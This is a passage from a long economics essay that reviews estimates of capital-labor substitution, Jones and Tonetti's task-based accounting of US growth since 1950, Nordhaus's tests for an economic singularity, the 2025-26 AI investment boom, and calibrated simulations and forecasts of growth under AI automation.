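Estimates also depend on how AI's price is measured. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of using leading AI models fell by 24.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, or by 38.5 percent after adjusting for the models' greater capability. Suppose a firm's spending on AI grew by 10 percent a year relative to its wage bill, wages were constant, and the falling price was the only cause. The elasticity would then be about 1.3 using the unadjusted price and about 1.2 using the adjusted one. But spending also grows because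 AI can do new things, so researchers again have to separate price effects from technical change.

### From σ to the task elasticity

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of σ as an upper bound on σ_T because firms automate more tasks when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. The simple task model from the previous section shows how far this can separate the two numbers. In that model, firms choose

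K/L = b/(1 − b) × (w/r)^σ_T

where b is the automated share of tasks.

Suppose σ_T is 0.3, machines do half the tasks (b = 0.5), and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital. If b stays fixed, firms use about 3 percent more capital per worker. If they also automate another 0.5 percent of all tasks, b/(1 − b) rises by 2 percent and capital per worker rises by about 5 percent instead of 3, so a researcher would measure a σ of 0.5. The gap between the measured σ and σ_T should be larger in studies that give firms more time to automate. Jones and Tonetti also cite the falling share of income that goes to computers as evidence that σ_T is low.

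But the upper bound depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Some tasks need both, as when a surgeon operates with a scalpel. Bontadini and colleagues note that without perfect substitution within tasks, estimates of σ mix substitution within tasks and between them, and only data on individual tasks could separate the two. In the extreme case, every task uses capital and labor in the same proportions, so a higher wage raises the cost of all tasks by the same percentage. Firms then have no reason to switch between tasks, and σ reflects only substitution within them. In that case, σ_T could be 0.8 even if the measured σ were 0.3.

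Defining tasks more narrowly makes perfect substitution more plausible, because a narrow task is more likely to be done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. A σ_T of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the estimates don't establish it. This uncertainty matters because the gains in Jones and Tonetti's static formula rise steeply with σ_T.

### When machines gain new abilities

Past estimates also cover a limited range of conditions. In Young's data, capital per unit of labor rose by less than 80 percent in 34 years. The argument about AI concerns increases of a hundredfold or more, with machines that can do things no earlier machine could. Growiec and Mućk (2015) let σ vary with quantities such as the ratio of capital to labor and fit their model to postwar US data. Their model can capture a gradual change in σ, but not the effect of abilities that machines didn't have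 during that period.

In the model of machine workers that Trammell and Korinek adapted from Hanson, σ changes abruptly. Researchers would measure it as exactly one until machine workers became worth building, however close the economy was to that point.

Trammell and Korinek accept that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is not above one today, and they treat AI's effect on it as the central question. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital and labor gross substitutes, which would make Piketty's account of inequality correct. They add that the change would be greater the more wrong Piketty was about the past. Low historical estimates of σ are therefore compatible with their forecast, but are not evidence that machines will acquire the necessary abilities.

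In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute capital for labor but doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. He relies on the threshold described earlier for imperfect substitutes, where accumulation stops if returns fall too low to cover depreciation and reward savers. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent.

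Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. In Jerbashian's European data, ICT equipment loses about 20 percent of its value a year, compared with less than 4 percent for traditional capital. If a fifth of all machines actually wore out each year and people saved 25 percent of output, machine productivity would have to exceed 0.8 for growth to last. At the usual depreciation rate of 5 percent, it would have to exceed only 0.2.

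But obsolescence differs from wear because an old chip can keep doing the same work after a better one comes out. It loses value because the same money now buys more computing power. Falling prices give investors a reason to wait, but they also let each dollar of saving add more machines. Obsolescence can therefore delay investment in AI without making lasting growth as hard to reach as the 0.8 figure suggests.

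## National accounts: automation and growth since 1950

Machines took over human work long before AI, so the national accounts should contain some evidence of how automation affects growth. Jones and Tonetti try to interpret that evidence using the task model, in which capital or labor does each task and tasks are complements. They use US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on private business from 1950 to 2023. Their data for agriculture also begin in 1950, and their data for four other industries cover 1987 to 2017.

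The quantity to be explained is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labor does not account for. TFP growth in US private business averaged 1.2 percent a year.

### How much faster machines improved than people

In the task model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch initially saves nothing, so by one definition automation has added nothing to TFP growth. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better at the task, while people would have improved only slowly. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring what new firms add to growth, since Apple and Google added very little in their first year but a great deal later.

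TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus any progress that raises output from all tasks equally. The gap is the annual rate at which machines improve at their tasks minus the rate at which people improve at theirs, in percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti cannot observe the baseline, so they infer it from the multiplier on labor, which they calculate from output per worker and labor's share of income. This multiplier grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With a task elasticity, σ_T, of 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks raises the multiplier by about 1.4 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which accounts for 2.4 points of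 annual growth. Subtracting this from 2.3 leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year.

The baseline is at most −0.1, so machines must account for all of TFP growth and a little more. Because capital earned 35 percent of income on average, the gap has to be at least about 3.6 points a year.

The baseline is near zero despite seven decades of progress partly because the official data count rising education as growth in labor, not TFP. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one from 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

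### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

The bounds depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks take at least as much labor, on average, as the human tasks that remain. They reason that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and that tasks people do badly take a lot of labor. The assumption is plausible but untested.

The automation rate is harder to defend. No statistical agency records how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that a person could in principle do, then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did on average about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

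Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement" and haven't yet repeated it often enough to give a margin of error. The method is still rough. Their printed instructions for the motor vehicle industry, for example, tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. The instructions also cover only tasks that existed in 1950, which leaves out newer work, much of it done by people rather than machines. Jones and Tonetti would reply that new jobs are new ways of doing old tasks. If they are wrong about that, the true automation rate is probably lower than 1.7 percent.

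A lower rate would change the result a great deal, as the table shows.

| Sector | Gap (points a year) | Gap if the automation rate is half as high | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
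| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

*Lower bounds from Jones and Tonetti, with σ_T = 0.3. In the last column, automation stops in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the other sectors.*

If the automation rate is halved, automation explains only 1.2 points of the growth in labor's multiplier. That leaves a baseline of up to 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, so machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people. Halving the automation rate has the same effect on the bounds as assuming that newly automated tasks took only half as much labor as the average human task.

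The results are less sensitive to σ_T. At 0.1 the gap for private business is still at least 2.2 points, and at 0.5 it is at least 6.2.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

The last column of the table estimates what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks. Because tasks are complements, the automated ones would have become cheap and taken a shrinking share of spending. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, and improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to output. TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent at most, compared with its actual rise of about 2.4-fold.

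The industries lose less partly because automation stops later in most of them, which leaves less time for the losses to build up. The experiment also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even without new uses for them. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted.

If the 87 percent is roughly right, better machines, like additional machines, have diminishing returns on a fixed list of tasks, and the US economy kept growing because the list got longer. But this figure depends on the same automation rate. At half that rate, the method's lower bound on the loss would be only a few percent of TFP growth.

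Other evidence makes it likely that at least some machines improved much faster than people. In a 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. But computers generate only a few percent of national income, so their progress doesn't show how fast the average machine improved.

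### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

The share of income that goes to computers is a separate check on whether tasks are complements. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, this share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously over the same decades.

As the amount of computing grows, its share of income rises if it easily substitutes for other inputs and falls if it complements them, as with capital in general. The fall in its share after 2000 therefore suggests an elasticity of substitution below one, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* presents the fall as a sign of weak links.

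It is less clear how far below one the elasticity is. Suppose computing power grew a hundredfold relative to output after 2000 and nothing else changed. An elasticity of 0.3 would have cut computers' share of income from 4.3 percent to practically zero. The actual fall to 3.0 percent fits an elasticity of about 0.93. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 can still be right if people kept finding new tasks for computers, because each new use raises the share. People surely did find new tasks, but measuring the effect would require an estimate of automation, which is the weakest part of the data.

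### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Jones and Tonetti's accounting explains past growth. In the published version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks whether current data show signs that growth will accelerate. In the 2017 draft, he defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

The tests come from a model in which information technology makes capital more productive every year. If σ is above one, capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. Nordhaus uses the 80 percent share to estimate how far away the singularity is.

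| Sign of an approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found in US data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above one | Estimates close to one | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000; would reach 80% around 2100 | Positive, but distant |
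| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century from 80% | Positive, but distant |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | No broad rise in their TFP growth | Negative |

*Results from the 2017 draft.*

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss much of the benefit of digital technology. If they underestimated improvements in the computers and software that other industries buy, those industries would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Their measured TFP growth would then rise, but Nordhaus found that it hadn't.

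Nordhaus also examined consumer spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. People spent a slightly falling share of their income on whatever was getting cheaper fastest. The resulting drag on consumption growth, known as Baumol's effect, was small, at about 0.1 percentage point a year. Growth could speed up if that share rose instead.

The 2021 article concludes that the singularity is not near. Trammell and Korinek report that unpublished work by one of them extends the analysis to 2025 and reaches the same conclusions. That work also examines the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and finds little sign that machines are starting to build other machines without people.

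The capital–output ratio is one of the weaker tests because it could move in either direction. An economy that ran on capital alone could have less capital relative to output than today's, because each machine would produce more. In the earlier examples, capital is worth three years of output now but would be worth only one if machine productivity were 1. The dates are also weak evidence because they extend past trends in a straight line, while the theory predicts that those trends would bend.

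The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* drops the capital–output test for this reason. It follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In the July 2026 update, six are neutral, including output growth, labor productivity and TFP. Four, including higher real interest rates and faster growth in electricity generation, give mild evidence of a transformation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the stock of private business assets, give strong evidence. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

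The lab rates evidence as "strong" by comparing each indicator with a forecast that holds it at its 2010 trend level, so a trend that just continues can eventually count as strong evidence. Both of the indicators rated strong were already rising long before generative AI.

The most relevant indicator for the argument about accumulable labor is the share of spending on electronics that goes to capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making electronics without human labor at any stage. The share has been flat or slightly declining. The highest share for any industry is also lower than it was at its peak earlier this century.

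### The investment boom of 2025 and 2026

Investment has changed more than any other indicator. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026), finds that spending on data centers and their computers was still growing rapidly in mid-2026. One measure, the capital spending that the largest technology companies report each quarter, includes some projects unrelated to AI and leaves out part of the data center capacity that the companies lease.

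Spending on AI data centers raises GDP whether or not AI replaces any workers. A new data center counts as output in the year it is built, just as a new hotel does. Building it also raises demand for labor at first, because it takes electricians and construction workers. If AI later does work that people used to do, the effect will appear in the industries that use AI, as more output per hour and a smaller share of income for workers.

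The effect of an investment boom on growth also fades unless spending keeps rising. Suppose companies raise their yearly spending on data centers by 1 percent of GDP and buy everything domestically. That adds about 1 percentage point to growth in the first year. If they spend the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

Imports reduce the effect further, because GDP counts only domestic production. If a US data center costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported chips, it adds $4 billion to US GDP. Soto and colleagues estimate the contribution of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment after subtracting imports. The contribution was substantial from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they jumped.

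Despite the boom, output growth in mid-2026 was still around its historical average, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. That is far below the 20 percent a year in Nordhaus's definition.

Productivity growth is also within its usual range in the lab's data, although it has picked up in recent years. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find small productivity effects from AI so far but expect large and lasting ones.

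Soto and colleagues also find that productivity grows faster in industries such as finance and information than in construction and hospitality, where AI can do less of the work. If AI were already raising productivity across the economy, that gap in growth should be widening, but it has been fairly stable over time.

One explanation is that most firms use AI very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains, which seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Firms can make such gains without replacing workers. Productivity gains from earlier technologies of this importance also came years after the investment, so small effects in 2026 don't rule out large ones later.

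Labor's share of income better fits the idea that capital is replacing labor. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, labor's share fell from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023. The Stanford lab's July 2026 update shows capital's share still trending upward, so labor's share was still falling.

Labor's share of income would fall if capital were replacing labor, but the decline has other possible causes. It began before generative AI, and offshoring and market power may have contributed. An investment boom can also lower labor's share. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and such shortages raise suppliers' profits even if no firm replaces a worker. If replacement were the main cause, productivity should be rising unusually fast in the industries that use AI most, but so far it isn't.

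### Why a threshold would leave little trace

The evidence so far counts against the view that capital is already replacing labor on a large scale. It is a much weaker guide to how soon that could happen, because the theory allows for sudden change.

In the earlier example with machine workers, nobody buys one while the price falls from $4 million to $400,000. During that time, growth, wages and capital's share of income are the same as if such machines were impossible. Someone who looked only at the national accounts couldn't tell whether the threshold was a year or a century away, but engineers who knew the machine's price could.

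Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about a transformation that begins with automated research. AI systems could improve greatly inside a few laboratories before affecting production elsewhere, so stable economic data can't rule out an abrupt change.

Gradual automation may also be hard to see, because workers in the task model can keep most of the income while doing few of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines do about four fifths of the tasks in private business, yet workers earn 58 percent of the income. In their projections, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never does can look alike for 75 years.

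Nordhaus gives the example of an airplane's crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on it. Productivity figures from the years with one pilot would not show when the last one could be removed.

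## Calibrated simulations of growth under AI

The national accounts can't show how close a threshold is, so economists also use growth models to simulate the coming decades. They first calibrate each model by choosing parameters that match known facts, such as capital's share of income. The results vary widely, even between simulations that use the same equations. Two economists ran one such simulation in which US growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and another in which income becomes infinite around 2060.

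### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti add research to the task model they use for past growth. People invest 20 percent of output in machines each year and spend another fixed share on research. Research produces ideas, which make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research, although new ideas also get harder to find. The task elasticity, σ_T, is 0.3.

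The slow version assumes that AI continues historical patterns. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the same gap as in the accounting for private business, and firms at first automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Growth then rises so gradually that income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Firms start by automating 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Growth is 4.2 percent at the start, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

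Both simulations start in 2020. The fast version is already wrong about its first years, because the US economy has not grown by 4 or 5 percent a year since then. Its date of 2060 is better read as about 40 years after the whole economy begins to automate like the computer industry, whenever that happens.

The numbers also changed between drafts, before the National Bureau of Economic Research released Jones and Tonetti's study as a working paper in November 2026. The figures above come from the March draft. In the January draft, which had no fast version, the income gain in 2060 was 19 percent instead of 13. Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give a gain of 15 percent. They also show faster growth in the fast version, at 13 percent in 2040, which would make the explosion come sooner. Bayesian Investor reports that a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2.

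### How close the slow version is to an explosion

Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between automation and research in a number called Φ. If total output rises by 1 percent, the additional research it pays for eventually raises output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is above one, each round of the feedback is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. When it is below one, growth settles at

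long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. With population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. The slow version therefore also reaches extremely fast growth, but only after far more than a century.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula that connects Φ to the data:

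Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Here 0.5 percent is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ_T), and 3 percent is the initial growth of total output. Φ passes one when firms automate 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The estimate for private business, 1.7 percent, comes from asking ChatGPT how many tasks firms have automated. At half that rate, Φ would be about 0.57 and the feedback would sustain long-run growth of only 1.3 percent a year. Nobody can rule out an error of that size, so the calibration doesn't establish whether growth would eventually explode.

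This uncertainty matters less for the next few decades, because growth changes slowly when Φ is near one. Even with a high Φ, growth takes decades to explode. A simplified equation for the fast version, using only Φ and initial growth, gives infinite income after 23 years. The full simulation reaches that point after about 40 years, because machines must first take over most of the remaining weak links.

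### Three endings that fit the same past

The model ranks tasks by how productive machines are at them relative to people. Jones and Tonetti fit this ranking to their estimates of the automated share since 1950, which contain no information about the 19 percent of tasks that people still do. A separate parameter sets how productive machines can become at the last task, and they choose three values for it only to illustrate the possibilities.

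| Assumption about the last tasks | Capital's eventual share of income | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all of them | 100% | Growth explodes in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
| The share that needs people shrinks toward zero | About 36% | Growth rises toward 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
| People always do 3% of tasks | 0% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

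*Results from the March 2026 draft. Growth is per person.*

The three paths look alike for 75 years in the slow version, so an economist in 2090 could have decades more data and still not know which outcome to expect. Evidence about the tasks themselves would help, such as whether any robot can rewire an old building at any price.

In this model, output per person rises about 18-fold as the human share of tasks falls from 19 to 3 percent and workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth then slows if the share never falls further. The speed of automation may therefore matter more for a forecast of the next few decades than whether automation is ever complete.

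### Objections to the projections

Coey expects companies to aim research at the bottlenecks. If that doubled the automation rate to 3.4 percent a year, Φ would be about 1.8 under the approximate formula, close to its value in the fast version. Jones and Tonetti can reply that inventors have always had reasons to work on bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes the effect. That is a good reply for the past, but it is weaker if AI makes it possible to automate work that no earlier research could have automated.

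One reply to Coey's proposal for a stock of digital workers is that people in the existing model can already accumulate machines that do any automated task. Digital workers would still change the results if they could do many human tasks that other machines do badly, because those tasks would then become automatable all at once. If digital workers took over half of the tasks that people still do, and the displaced workers moved to the other half, the multiplier on labor would rise about 2.7-fold. At 1.7 percent a year, automating that half would take 40 years. The historical calibration has no such jump, so this seems to me the most important objection.

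Another objection is that AI may change parameters that the model treats as fixed. Jones and Tonetti use past data to set how quickly research gets harder, but AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. If this raised the long-run response of ideas to research spending from one third to one half, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth in the slow version would become explosive. But starting from growth of 2 percent a year, the simplified equation puts the explosion about 120 years away, and its date for the fast version was too early by almost half. Such a change would therefore affect the long-run outcome but make little difference this century. Coey admits that the evidence for it so far is anecdotal.

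The model also has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. The fast version partly makes up for this by having all machines improve as fast as computers have, but that pace is still an assumption based on the past.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and argues that the model's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, not from the automation rate. The simulations don't support this, because the slow and fast versions have the same elasticity and their growth differs because of how quickly machines improve and take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's forecast of general-purpose robots around 2030 implies much faster automation, which would produce much faster growth in the model.

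### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues simulate only the years to 2030. They published the model through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones, a co-author, has been a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of one of his articles.

In this model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. The model assumes that robots don't advance, which is the main reason the simulation stops in 2030. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear. It also specifies how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment.

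| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Gain compared with no AI | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | none | 60% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% |

The GDP figures come from Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, and the labor shares come from 葛 (2026), *程序员转行电工？*, a Chinese news report on the study.

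In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 percent higher because workers such as electricians and nurses become relatively scarce. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence about which scenario is closest.

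Tasks are complements in both models, but this growth is much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's fast version because automation is faster. About 62 percent of the labor force does cognitive work, so automating almost half of that work in four years means automating roughly 8 percent of the remaining human work each year. In Jones and Tonetti's fast version, that rate starts at 4 percent.

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5 and apply it to individual pieces of work, such as the review of one contract. Reviewing one contract twice doesn't make up for leaving another unreviewed, so a low elasticity is reasonable. But firms could respond to high wages by giving AI the second contract as well. The model leaves out most of that response because the scenario fixes in advance how widely firms use AI.

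Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, since research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and it can't produce an explosion.

### What more capital would do in the extreme scenario

Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labor's share is one quarter smaller but the economy is one third larger. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, uses this as an example of how labor's share can fall without reducing labor income. The result depends heavily on how much capital people add.

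The model assumes that people supply more capital when its return is higher, without modeling their saving decisions explicitly. In the long run, people build enough machines to bring the return back to its usual level, so workers receive all the gains from higher productivity. By 2030 they have not had time to build that many, so owners of capital keep much of the gain as a higher return.

The next table shows how much this matters. The first row uses the GDP and labor share of the extreme scenario and assumes that the capital stock in 2030 is 20 percent larger than it would be without AI. The other rows change only the amount of capital.

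| Capital stock | GDP | Labor share | Total labor income | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No larger than without AI | +19% | 41% | −19% | +77% |
| 20% larger | +32% | 45% | unchanged | +51% |
| 81% larger (full adjustment) | +62% | 55% | +50% | unchanged |

*Author's own arithmetic with a CES function and an elasticity of 0.5. All changes are relative to an economy without AI, and AI does the same tasks in every row.*

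The same AI systems could therefore lower total labor income by a fifth or raise it by half, depending on investment. Full adjustment would take a capital stock 81 percent larger, far more than people could build in four years. Some of the loss to workers in the extreme scenario would be temporary if AI stopped advancing in 2030 and investment caught up.

More capital would still not produce lasting growth. If AI did the tasks it does in the extreme scenario, even unlimited capital could raise GDP to at most 2.9 times its level without AI. In an economy without AI, the ceiling is 1.7 times that level.

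### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation, with machines able to do everything people can after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in a more aggressive one. In their model, tasks are complements and households decide how much to save. Long-run growth after full automation is 18 percent a year, as in the earlier saving example, which uses the same numbers.

How long wages rise before they collapse depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation. Capital accumulation makes labor scarcer, but automation eventually leaves too few human tasks to keep it scarce.

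A simpler economy shows the effect of timing. Machines start out doing 75 percent of the tasks, capital earns 40 percent of income, and people save a fixed 25 percent of output.

| Time until machines can do all tasks | Highest wage | Wage falls below its starting level | Wage reaches its lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% above the start, in year 7 | After about 11 years | 83% below the start, by year 18 |
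| 5 years | At the start | Immediately | 83% below the start, by year 4 |

*Author's own arithmetic, with σ_T = 0.5, machine productivity of 0.5 and depreciation of 5 percent. The automated share rises by the same number of percentage points each year.*

In the 20-year case, wages are at a record high in year 7 but later fall, and output has quadrupled by the time they reach their lowest level. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that automation is good for workers in general, because they don't show what happens when machines take over the last tasks.

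The size of the wage collapse depends on the assumption that neither people nor machines become more productive at individual tasks. If both did, wages would grow again from the lower level after the collapse. The result also requires full automation, and Korinek and Suh assume its date in their simulation.

### Letting investment set the pace

In the simulations by Korinek and his co-authors, economic activity does not speed up AI. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, makes the pace of automation depend on investment. Spending on chips and research increases computing power and improves algorithms, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the additional output pays for more chips. This is the most direct form of the argument that AI makes labor accumulable, because people can buy more automation as well as more machines.

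GATE's main output is a set of paths for investment, automation and economic growth, not a single forecast. Epoch AI put the model online so that users can adjust its parameters and see how the paths change.

The crucial input is how much computing power full automation would take. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales suggest that computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 10 years to reach 10,000 times what AI uses now, and about 15 years to reach a million times. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, and a slowdown in investment would lengthen them. But no measurement yet shows how much full automation would need, or whether computing power is enough for physical work.

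The elasticity between labor and AI could also change as AI spreads. *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, studies computer vision, where a firm must first pay to train or adapt a model for each task. Large firms can spread this fixed cost over more work, so they automate first. In the paper's model, which uses US data for 2023 and assumes that computing prices keep falling, automation reaches 23 percent of firms by 2035. Those firms employ 60 percent of workers.

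In this simulation, the elasticity between labor and AI starts above one and later falls below it, so labor's share first declines and then recovers. The elasticity plausibly falls because cheaper computing at first lets AI do many new tasks, but later mostly lowers the cost of tasks it already does. If so, an elasticity above one while AI is spreading would be weak evidence that capital could sustain growth afterwards, since the theory requires the elasticity to stay above one.

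### Which assumptions produce the differences

The elasticity between tasks is below one in every economy-wide simulation with results in the table, so it can't explain why those results differ so much. Most of the difference comes from how fast machines take over tasks and whether they eventually take over all of them.

| Simulation | What machines take over, and how fast | Elasticity between tasks | Supply of capital | Result | Assumption that matters most |
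|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Production and research tasks; at first 1.7% of the remaining ones a year | 0.3 | 20% of output invested | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Machines improve at their average past pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | The same tasks; at first 4% of the remaining ones a year | 0.3 | 20% of output invested | Infinite income around 2060, unless some tasks always need people | All machines improve like computers |
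| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030; no advance in robots | 0.5 | Rises with the return on capital | Growth of 15% and a labor share of 45% in 2030 | AI advances and spreads very quickly |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks within 5 or 20 years | Below one | Households choose how much to save | Long-run growth of 18%; wages eventually collapse | Machines can do every task by a fixed date |
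| *GATE* | A share of tasks that rises with computing power and better algorithms | Depends on the user's settings | Investment responds to the gains from AI | Paths that depend on the settings | Computing power needed for full automation |

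## Forecasts by economists and AI developers

Forecasters of growth under AI have to judge how soon machines will be able to do human work and how quickly firms will adopt them, so two forecasters can accept the same growth theory and still disagree widely. Their forecasts show what informed people believe about the argument's premises, but don't test whether accumulable labor would remove diminishing returns to capital.

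Some of the highest forecasts come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Growth this fast would require machines to replace people in most work and firms to adopt them within years.

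The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue against these forecasts but agree that replacing labor with capital can remove diminishing returns in a textbook Solow model, and that seemingly harmless parameter values can then make growth explode. They also think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

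### From income levels to growth rates

Moll and Imas suggest starting instead by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Someone who answers "twice as rich" expects growth to average 4.7 percent a year, more than double the recent US rate. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten to reach the same level.

| Yearly growth | Whose figure | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
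|---|---|---|
| 2% | Recent US trend | 1.3 |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas, baseline | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4.2–8.1 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 |
| 100% | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read the advice | about 33,000 |

*The multiples are the author's own arithmetic.*

The last row may be unfair to Douglas, since two doublings in a decade would need growth of only 15 percent a year. Amodei and Aschenbrenner described what AI could do, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of what it will do.

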